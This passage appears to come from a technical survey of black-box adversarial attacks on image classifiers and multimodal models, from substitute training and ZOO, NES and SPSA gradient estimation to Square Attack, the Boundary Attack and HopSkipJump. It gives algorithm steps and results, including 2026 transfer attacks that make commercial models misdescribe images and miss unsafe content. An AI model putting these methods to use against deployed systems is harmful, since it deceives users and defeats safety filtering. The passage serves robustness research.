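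An attacker can address this problem by copying the target more closely. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who can reproduce the target accurately enough can attack any model with white-box errors. The practical questions are how many of the target's answers the attacker needs and how much information each answer must contain.

### Copying a defense from its logits

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes one way to train a substitute that matches the target more closely, for an attacker who can read the target's logits. The attacker makes many copies of each image to be attacked and adds random noise of different strengths to them. The attacker then collects the target's logits for these noisy copies and trains the substitute to minimize the mean squared difference between its logits and the target's.

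The noise rarely changes the target's label, but it slightly changes the logits, and the substitute learns from these changes which directions lower the correct class's score. Probabilities would be less useful because rounding can erase small differences, as it does in a saturated network. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker runs Carlini and Wagner's attack on it, checking at each step whether the target already misclassifies the image.

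On an undefended MNIST network, an attack using a substitute trained with noise needed an average change of l2 size 1.57 to fool the target. With a substitute trained without noise, the attack needed 3.10, and a white-box attack needed 1.25. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit of seeing the weights from the logits.

The method also worked on several defenses that hide the gradient:

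- Random feature nullification sets a random half of the pixels to zero each time it classifies an image. The attack fooled it on all 100 test digits, with an average change of 2.13 if the image had to succeed in more than half of 100 trials and 2.96 if it had to succeed in more than 90.
- Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, failed on all 100 test images when the attacker used four substitutes. The average change was 2.79.
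- SafetyNet adds a detector that rounds the network's internal values and so has no useful gradient. The attacker trained another substitute to imitate the detector, and 98% of the resulting digits fooled the classifier and passed as normal.

The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were large. The standard l2 budget for that dataset is 0.5, and even a change of 8/255 to every component has an l2 size of only 1.74. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't mean the model has no robustness at the usual budgets.

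For comparison, *Stochastic Substitute Training* also reports how Papernot and colleagues' label-only method did against the same defenses. The method never succeeded against SafetyNet. Against thermometer encoding, it succeeded on 1% of images with changes of size 1.73 and on 7% with changes of size 3.40. Athalye and colleagues' white-box attack had reduced such a model to 30% accuracy with changes of about 1.73, so the label-only substitute missed most of the errors.

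Logits probably help less than the comparison suggests. The label-only attack began with 150 images and took a single FGSM step, without checking the result on the target. The logit-based attack had 80,000 noisy images for each of its four CIFAR-10 substitutes and took hundreds of steps, with constant feedback from the target.

Defense-GAN was harder to copy. Its generator removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier, so the logits hardly vary and the substitute has little to learn from. Attacks using this substitute succeeded on 80% of the digits tried, but there were only 15. An ordinary network trained on noisy digits with their correct labels, and not on Defense-GAN's outputs, worked better as a substitute. Attacks using it fooled Defense-GAN on all 100 digits tried, with smaller changes on average, although the attacker still checked each image on the target during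 the attack.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models private, which denies outsiders the gradient as effectively as any masking defense. These models can describe pictures and answer questions about them. Many such systems first pass an image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers representing its content. A language model then works from those numbers. Good encoders are freely available, and the best known is CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

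Recent attacks use open encoders as surrogates instead of training a copy of the target. The attacker alters a source image so that the open encoders represent it like a different image, then gives it to the commercial model. Making the altered image requires no queries to that model.

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested such an attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, using five open models as surrogates and 1,000 pairs of images per model. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 (an l-infinity limit). It counted as a success if another language model rated the commercial model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image as similar enough.

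| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |

This task is harder than fooling MetaMind's classifier, where any wrong digit counted as a success, because the model has to describe a particular picture that the attacker has chosen. The judging does not seem to have been too lenient, since the weakest attack in the study's main comparison scored 0.1% on average by the same standard.

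Attacks have improved quickly. On six slightly older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two methods published in 2025 succeeded 34.8% and 39.7% of the time on average, and Jia and colleagues' new one 75.0%. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found a similar jump with a different method that uses only three versions of CLIP. It averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for the same two earlier methods. Low transfer rates in 2025 therefore reflected the attacks of the time at least as much as the models' robustness. (Rates from different studies are only roughly comparable. One of the older methods scored 21.9% on GPT-5.4 in one study and 29.1% in the other.)

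Success depends heavily on the budget, as the results of Nie and colleagues show:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

A budget of 16/255 is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and some people can see the change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which participants judged about 30% of images altered at this budget to have been tampered with. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes detected the change too. It zoomed in on an area it called "glitchy", but its final answer was still close to the attacker's picture.

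More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The attack also made models miss unsafe content in images. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Jia and colleagues tried cleaning the images before giving them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six cleaning methods lowered it to 58.7%.

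The similarity between surrogate and target still matters, as it did for digit classifiers. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, reports a preliminary test in which adversarial images succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the EVA-CLIP variant, and 45% and 39% on two encoders from other families. Using several surrogates helps find changes that don't depend on one model's peculiarities. Against GPT-4o, attacks using either of two surrogates alone succeeded 13% and 16% of the time, while attacks using both succeeded 41% of the time. Adding a third surrogate raised the success rate only to 43%, and a fourth to 45%.

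## How do output scores reveal a direction without a gradient?

A substitute helps only if its errors resemble the target's. If the target returns probabilities or other scores, attackers can skip the substitute and measure the target's slope directly. They change the input slightly, send it to the target, and check whether the scores have moved in the direction they want. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use a function's values but not its derivatives.

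### One pixel value at a time

The simplest measurement changes a single component of the input by a small amount h, once up and once down. If eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the i-th component of the gradient is approximately

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Estimating a full gradient this way takes two queries per component, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. For Inception v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

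In each round, the ZOO attack estimates 128 randomly chosen components of the gradient rather than all of them, using a step of h = 0.0001, and updates only those coordinates. On ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which cuts the number of components from 268,203 to 3,072.

The loss compares the logarithms of the returned probabilities. The softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, and that sum cancels out of the difference:

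log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

At the normal temperature, an attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the gap between two logits by subtracting the logarithms of their probabilities. Carlini and Wagner had used this gap to get around distillation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

ZOO fooled undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every image tried. Its changes to the images were almost as small as those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, with an average l2 size of 1.50 against 1.48 on MNIST and 0.20 against 0.18 on CIFAR-10. FGSM examples from a substitute trained by Papernot and colleagues' method fooled the same networks 40.6% of the time on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10. The substitute needed only a few thousand labels in total, while ZOO could use hundreds of thousands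 of queries on a single image.

Against Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries per image. The researchers also picked a photograph of a bagel on which this attack had failed. Making the network call it a grand piano took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the components at once. Draw a vector u whose d components are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and query the target at x + σu and x − σu. For a small σ,

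( L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ) / 2σ ≈ g · u

The slope along u is a single number, g · u. Multiplying it by u gives the vector (g · u)u, whose i-th component is the sum of gⱼuⱼuᵢ over all j. The product uⱼuᵢ averages 1 when i and j are the same and 0 when they differ, so the i-th component averages gᵢ and the whole vector averages exactly g.

*Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2022) illustrates that a single probe still gives a poor estimate of g, because the estimate always lies along the line of u, which is nearly perpendicular to g in high dimensions. But the estimate never points against g, because their dot product is (g · u)², which cannot be negative.

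Averaging improves the estimate. Let ĝ be the average of n such vectors. Its dot product with g is ‖g‖² on average, and its squared length averages ‖g‖²(n + d + 1)/n. When n and d are large, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

cos θ ≈ √( n / (n + d) )

| Directions n | Queries | Cosine for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Cosine for Inception v3 (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
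| 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

The linear example has 3,072 weights of ±0.1 and a starting score of 3. An attacker who follows a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.18 reaches the boundary in about a tenth of the distance needed in a typical random direction.

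Under an l-infinity budget, which lets the attacker move every pixel value, random directions lower the score more than single components for the same number of queries, even though their estimate has no better cosine similarity to the gradient. Suppose each gradient component has magnitude 0.1, and the attacker has 200 queries and a budget of 8/255. Measuring single components reveals 100 signs, and moving those components lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.3. An estimate from 100 random directions has the right sign for only about 57% of the components, but the attacker can move all 3,072 of them, which lowers the score by about 1.4. Reaching the boundary takes about 1,000 queries with random directions and 1,900 with single components. The advantage is larger for more fragile models, because a smaller majority of correct signs is enough to reach the boundary.

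In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimator, from a family of methods called natural evolution strategies (NES). They estimated a gradient from 50 queries, took a PGD step in the direction given by its signs, and repeated. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack made Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

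By the formula, each of those estimates had a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. This is enough because each estimate's error points in a new random direction, so over many steps the errors largely cancel while the small components along the gradient add up.

An attacker can save queries by comparing each L(x + σu) with L(x), because one query at x serves all the directions. The same number of queries then covers almost twice as many directions, but the curvature of the loss no longer cancels out. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, describes a method that uses this comparison.

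### The SPSA loop

Uesato and colleagues used a close relative called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which dates from 1992. They wanted to test defenses whose gradients were missing or misleading. The attack tries to lower the margin J, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit:

1. Start from a random point x within the perturbation budget.
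2. Draw n vectors v₁ to vₙ, setting each component to +1 or −1 by a coin flip.
3. For each vector, query the target at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ, and compute J for both.
4. Estimate the gradient as ĝ = (1/n) Σ [ J(x + δvᵢ) − J(x − δvᵢ) ] / 2δ · vᵢ.
5. Move x a short distance against ĝ.
6. Project x back to the nearest point within the budget.
7. Stop if the target now mislabels x by a comfortable margin. Otherwise, return to step 2.

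The coin flips work for the same reason as Gaussian numbers, because the product of two different components averages zero and the square of each is 1. In the main tests, n was 8,192 and the loop ran for up to 100 rounds. The researchers wanted to find errors reliably, so they did not try to save queries.

They also compared three estimators on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images and a budget of 2/255. The table gives the network's accuracy after up to 300 rounds.

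| Estimates per round | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES are practically equal. ZOO is far behind, although this version lacked the coarse grid that its designers used on ImageNet.

### Why a finite step can pass over masking

If σ were infinitely small, these methods would only reproduce the target's gradient at great expense, along with any masking. A finite σ changes what they measure. Ilyas and colleagues derive NES from the average loss over a cloud of points around the image:

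L_σ(x) = E[ L(x + σu) ]

The gradient of this smoothed loss is

∇L_σ(x) = E[ L(x + σu) · u ] / σ

The formula holds for any σ and needs no derivative of L. NES therefore measures the slope of the smoothed loss, even if the original loss has jumps or is flat almost everywhere.

Take the rippled loss L(t) = t − 0.02·sin(100t), whose slope at t = 0 is −1 although the loss rises over any longer distance. Averaging a sine wave over a Gaussian cloud makes the wave shallower and leaves its frequency the same:

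L_σ(t) = t − 0.02·exp(−(100σ)²/2)·sin(100t)

The straight part of the loss does not change. The slope at t = 0 becomes 1 − 2·exp(−(100σ)²/2).

| Width σ | Ripple height that remains | Slope at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 61% | −0.21 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 1.00 |

At σ = 0.05, the factor is exp(−12.5) and the ripples are practically gone. The estimate points the right way once σ exceeds about 0.012.

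An attack can therefore fail against masking even if it queries the target instead of differentiating it. ZOO's step of 0.0001 and Ilyas and colleagues' width of 0.001 would measure the slope of these ripples and send the attack backward. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) accordingly count finite-difference attacks among those that gradient masking can stop. The staircase that rounds pixels up to multiples of 1/255 causes a similar problem, because a probe must be wide enough to reach other steps before it can measure the overall slope.

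Wider probes average over a larger region, which can hide a nearby error that occupies only a small part of it. The probes can exceed the perturbation budget because only the final image has to stay within it.

### What SPSA found in the defenses of 2018

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against defenses without a usable gradient and white-box attacks against the others. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

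| Defense | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | about 1% | Gradient averaged over random draws |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

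The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images, because each query required a slow cleaning procedure. But it agrees with the 9% that Athalye and colleagues measured using BPDA.

The guided denoiser, the network that cleans images before classification, has an ordinary gradient, so attacking it did not require SPSA.

SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as one would expect if the network's gradient was informative and SPSA could only estimate it. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA found an error that PGD had missed. This was evidence that the network's 47% accuracy under attack did not come mainly from masking.

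### When the scores are flat too

Score-based attacks fail if the probes do not change the scores. For the saturated linear classifier with k = 100, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the score s is above 0.166. If the input has s = 2, two nearby queries both return 1, and the estimated slope is zero.

A query returns 1 unless the probe lowers s by more than 1.83, which is most of the way to the boundary. A Gaussian probe of width σ changes s by about σ. Even with σ = 0.5, which moves a typical pixel value by about half the full brightness range, only about one query in 8,000 would return anything other than 1. The flat region is so wide that smoothing can't help much here.

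The attacker can recover the slope if the service returns logits or a precise enough probability for the wrong class. Defenders can alter the scores, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) propose.

Ilyas and colleagues developed an attack for services that report scores for only the top few classes. It starts from an image of the class the attacker wants, so the service already reports a score for that class. The attacker then alternates between moving the image closer to the original photograph, while keeping the wanted class on the list, and using NES to raise that class's score. When the attacker could see only Inception v3's top class and that class's probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

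They also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. The service returned a varying number of labels with "confidence scores" that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. Starting from a picture of a dog, the attack produced an image within 0.1 of a photograph of skiers. The service labeled this image "dog" with a score of 91%.

### Searching without an estimate

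An attacker can use random search instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the image, sends the changed image to the target model, and keeps the change only if the scores improve.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a version called SimBA. The attacker prepares a list of mutually perpendicular directions q, each of length 1, and takes them in random order:

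1. Query x + εq. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
2. If it does not, query x − εq and keep that change if the probability falls.
3. If neither works, leave x as it is and go on to the next direction.

Here ε is the step size, not the budget. Because the directions are perpendicular and the attacker never reuses one, T accepted steps produce a total change of length exactly ε√T. With a step size of 0.2, for example, 100 accepted steps produce a change of length 2. In principle, halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same total length.

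The directions can be single pixel values or wave patterns that cover the image. Guo and colleagues found that 98% of low-frequency waves lowered the correct class's probability when added with the better sign, compared with 73% of single pixel values. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack needed a median of 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. But it failed slightly more often with waves, probably because some images cannot be made adversarial with low-frequency waves alone. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) found that even directions derived from other networks' gradients did no better than well-tuned waves, which suggests that waves are close to the best fixed set of directions.

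SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision. In a test on 50 images, it removed the top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 queries. After one attack, the service labeled a picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun".

Square Attack makes much larger changes. It lowers the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, using the whole l-infinity budget from the start:

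1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each color by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Within it, propose a change of +ε or −ε from the original image for each color, choosing the sign at random.
3. Query the new image. Keep the square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, making the squares smaller over time, until the margin is negative and the label has changed.

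Each proposal takes one query. On a 299 × 299 image, the first squares are about 67 pixels wide. The square shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image, and a block of uniform color can shift every input to a filter at once. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and chose each sign independently, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401.

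The next table compares Square Attack with two other score-based attacks on ImageNet. Bandits estimates a gradient and carries information from one step to the next, while SignHunter flips the signs of blocks of pixels, starting with large blocks. The figures are the average number of queries per successful attack, with the failure rate after 10,000 queries in parentheses.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
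|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

For VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were usually enough to cause a misclassification. However, these models were undefended, and the budget of 0.05 is about three times the RobustBench standard for ImageNet.

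Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against l-infinity changes, and PGD was known to perform badly on this masked model when the budget was in l2. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the model's accuracy under several attacks, giving each black-box attack 10,000 queries.

| l2 budget | PGD, 100 restarts | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
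| 2.5 | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

SimBA estimates no gradient but found fewer errors than PGD or Bandits at every budget, so avoiding gradients alone does not explain Square Attack's success. The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. SimBA takes small steps that it cannot undo, and can get stuck wherever the score is locally misleading. Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget in every proposal and can later replace a square it accepted earlier.

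Square Attack, which uses random search, can also match strong white-box attacks. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, 50 runs of it lowered the measured accuracy to 92.58%, below the best white-box result at the time, 93.33%. But random search, like SPSA, needs scores that change with the input. If the target returns 1 for every proposal, no proposal improves the margin, and the attacker has no information to guide the search.

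### Results from 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is still the usual point of comparison, though newer methods improve on it in some respects. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports success on every image within 3,500 queries, but with a slightly larger l-infinity change than its competitors. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) presents a smoothing method that matched Square Attack's 100% success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller changes, but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

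The stripes are less effective on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of scanning it with filters. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), Square Attack still fooled a transformer on 99.9% of images, but the median number of queries rose to 102. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries and the paper's own attack, RIBA, needed far fewer, but Square Attack needed fewer on average over all images.

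In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues moved the search out of pixel space in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps, and many such models work on a compressed version of the image called a latent. The attack adds some noise to a photograph's latent, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. At each step, a score-based method adjusts the latent using the target model's outputs.

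With at most 720 queries per image, the best basic version of the attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The strongest attack that used only surrogate models lowered it to 17.7%. Steering the diffusion model toward the target model's second-ranked class took up to five more queries and lowered accuracy to 6.1%, but made the images look less natural by a standard statistical measure.

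The methods ranked in almost the reverse of their order in pixel space. NES and a one-sided variant reduced accuracy to 12.6% and 12.1%, compared with 24.1% for Square Attack and 70.8% for SimBA. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of changing every component of the latent at once. Square-shaped changes also lose much of their purpose in a latent, because the target model's filters never process it directly.

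The same approach lowered the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks from 83.2% to 9.6% without any steering. The attack limits the size of each adjustment to the latent but not the resulting change to the pixels, so these figures do not measure robust accuracy under any standard limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training against small pixel changes was not meant to stop unbounded ones.

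## How can an attacker find the directions from labels alone?

If a model returns only labels, small changes to a correctly classified image reveal no slope because the label stays the same. Very close to the decision boundary, however, a tiny change can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, even if it looks nothing like the original, and move along the boundary toward the original.

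### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large image classifiers:

1. Start from an image of random pixel values that the model mislabels. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class, start from a real image of that class.
2. Make a small random move sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
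3. If the model still mislabels the image, move it slightly closer to the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model mislabels that too. Otherwise go back to the previous one, and repeat from step 2.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attacker makes the moves shorter. The inward steps shrink as the image approaches the closest point it can reach, and the attack ends when they are nearly zero.

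Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on distilled networks using only the top label. It found adversarial perturbations with a median l2 size of about 1.8 on MNIST, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary network, and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13. So distillation moved the boundary a little on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had found much the same with access to the logits.

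They also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. Most of the images in this test needed much larger changes than ImageNet photographs did, and some had slightly visible noise. It covered only a few selected pictures, so it gives no success rate.

On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, although far fewer were enough to make the change to the image hard to see.

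### Turning labels into distances

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, showed how to compute a smoothly varying number from labels alone. Their attack, OPT, searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the point along θ where the label changes. An attacker can measure g(θ) by binary search, starting with one point that has the correct label and one that has a wrong label, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes. The minimum of g over all directions is the size of the smallest adversarial change.

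For the saturated linear classifier, whose boundary lies 2 away from the image, this function is

g(θ) = 2 / cos φ

where φ is the angle between θ and the most sensitive direction, −w. The distance is 4 at an angle of 60 degrees, 2.8 at 45 degrees and 2 at zero. It changes gradually with the angle, so an attacker can follow its slope. The confidence constant k, which made the classifier's own gradient vanish, does not appear in the formula.

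OPT estimates the slope of g with random directions, as the score-based attacks do for the loss:

ĝ = ( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) / β · u

The attack averages 20 such estimates per step. Cheng and colleagues proved that if g is smooth and the binary searches are accurate enough, the number of steps needed to reach a point where g is nearly flat grows in proportion to the number of input components. That point may be only a local minimum. Each evaluation of g requires a binary search, so each step takes many queries.

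On CIFAR-10, OPT reached an average l2 change of 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after about 220,000. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed only 0.101. Brendel and colleagues had found the Boundary Attack about as good as that white-box attack, but Cheng and colleagues point out that Brendel's group had not tuned the white-box attack for each image.

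OPT also works on models that have no gradient. Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small trees. Their model classified 98.09% of MNIST digits correctly, but OPT found changes that fooled it, with an average l2 size of 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. The trees were easier to fool than their convolutional network for the same digits, which required an average change of 1.01 even after 126,000 queries.

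### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every proposal that the model labels correctly. Those proposals are also informative, because the opposite move would probably have gone deeper into the wrong class. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled proposals. Below, x* is the original image, and φ(x) is +1 if the model mislabels x and −1 if it does not.

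1. Start from an image that the model mislabels, such as the original blended with enough random noise.
2. Run a binary search on the straight line between this image and x*. Stop just on the wrong side of the boundary, at a point x.
3. Draw B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and query the model at x + δu_b for each, with a small δ.
4. Average the directions, each multiplied by its label: v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.
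5. Move x along v. In round t, try a step of length ‖x − x*‖ / √t, and halve it until the model mislabels the result.
6. Return to step 2.

The average in step 4 works because it reverses the probes that land on the correct side and leaves the others unchanged, so every probe it adds points toward the wrong side. Their components along the boundary have random signs and mostly cancel.

Step 5 usually moves the image temporarily farther from the original but deeper into the wrong class, so the next binary search can move it farther back toward x* before reaching the boundary. For attacks with an l-infinity budget, HopSkipJump steps along the signs of v, as FGSM does with the gradient.

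Chen and colleagues set the probe length δ to the current distance from x* divided by the number of components d. The binary search has to place x even closer to the boundary than δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to a flat boundary, so a probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d across it. If x were much farther than δ/√d from the boundary, nearly all the probes would return the same label. For a CIFAR-10 image, each search needs about 18 queries to get close enough.

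Even then, x is slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so more than half of the probes tend to return +1. HopSkipJump subtracts the average label from each label before multiplying it by the probe's direction. This makes the estimate less noisy when the labels are split unevenly.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let S(x) be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so that the boundary lies where S = 0. Theorem 2 in the paper by Chen and colleagues bounds the angle between the expected value of v and the gradient of S:

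cos ∠( E[v], ∇S ) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of S can change near x. The theorem assumes that such a limit exists, that the gradient is not zero, and that x lies exactly on the boundary. As δ shrinks, the bound approaches 1, so the expected estimate comes closer to pointing straight across the boundary.

The theorem can still apply when gradients are masked, because the attack uses only the sign of S. We can replace S with any function that has the same sign and meets the theorem's conditions. For the saturated linear classifier, we can use the raw score −s(x) instead of the probabilities. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so L is zero and the bound equals 1 for every k.

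However, E[v] is the average over infinitely many probes. The theorem does not bound the error of an estimate from 100 or 1,000 probes, and the separate proof that the whole attack converges assumes an exact gradient.

### How many probes an attacker needs

If the boundary is flat around x, a short calculation gives the number of queries needed. Let n be the boundary's normal, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. The length of a probe u doesn't affect which side of the boundary it lands on, so we can draw each component of u independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

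The label is +1 when n · u is positive and −1 when it is negative. Along the normal, each probe therefore contributes φ · (n · u) = |n · u|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The label is independent of the other d − 1 perpendicular directions. In each of these, the average of B probes has mean 0 and variance 1/B, so together they add a squared length of about d/B. The cosine between the estimate and the normal is then approximately

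cos θ ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + d/B) = 1 / √(1 + πd/(2B))

| Probes B | Cosine for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Cosine for ResNet-50 (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The first row is the average for a random direction. (The value of 0.018 for CIFAR-10 in the table for scores is the root-mean-square, which is slightly larger.)

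For scores, the corresponding formula was √(n/(n + d)), where n was the number of random directions. Setting the two cosines equal gives B = πn/2, so labels need about 57% more probes than scores for the same alignment, which is a small increase given that each answer is only a yes or a no. Labels can still take fewer queries, since the two-sided score estimate takes two queries per direction and a label probe takes one. An estimate with a cosine of 0.18 takes 200 queries with two-sided scores and about 157 with labels. However, the label-only attacker also has to find the boundary first, and find it again after every step.

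The formula also shows how an attacker can use fewer queries. If the attacker draws all the probes from a smaller subspace of m dimensions, m replaces d, and the result is multiplied by the cosine between the normal and that subspace. For ResNet-50, smooth patterns on a grid of 56 × 56 pixels have 9,408 dimensions. If their cosine with the normal is 0.5, then 1,000 probes give an overall cosine of 0.13, twice the 0.06 in the table.

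### The saturated classifier

HopSkipJump works even on the saturated linear classifier with k = 100, where both the gradient and the score-based estimate were zero. Suppose the image has 3,072 components and its nearest boundary point is at distance 2, but the first binary search ends at a boundary point at distance 10.

With 100 probes, the cosine between the estimate and −w is 0.14. After a step of length 10 and another binary search, the attacker is about 8.4 from the original. With 1,000 probes in that first round, the distance would be about 4.8, and with 5,000 it would be about 3.3.

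Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes per round and increase the number in proportion to √t. If the errors in successive estimates are unrelated, this schedule reduces the distance to about 3.5 after ten rounds and 2,500 queries, and to about 2.7 after twenty rounds and 6,600 queries. These figures are the same for every k.

### HopSkipJump on real networks

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the two earlier ones on undefended networks. The table gives the median l2 size of the change after a fixed number of queries, when any wrong label counts as a success.

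| Network | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
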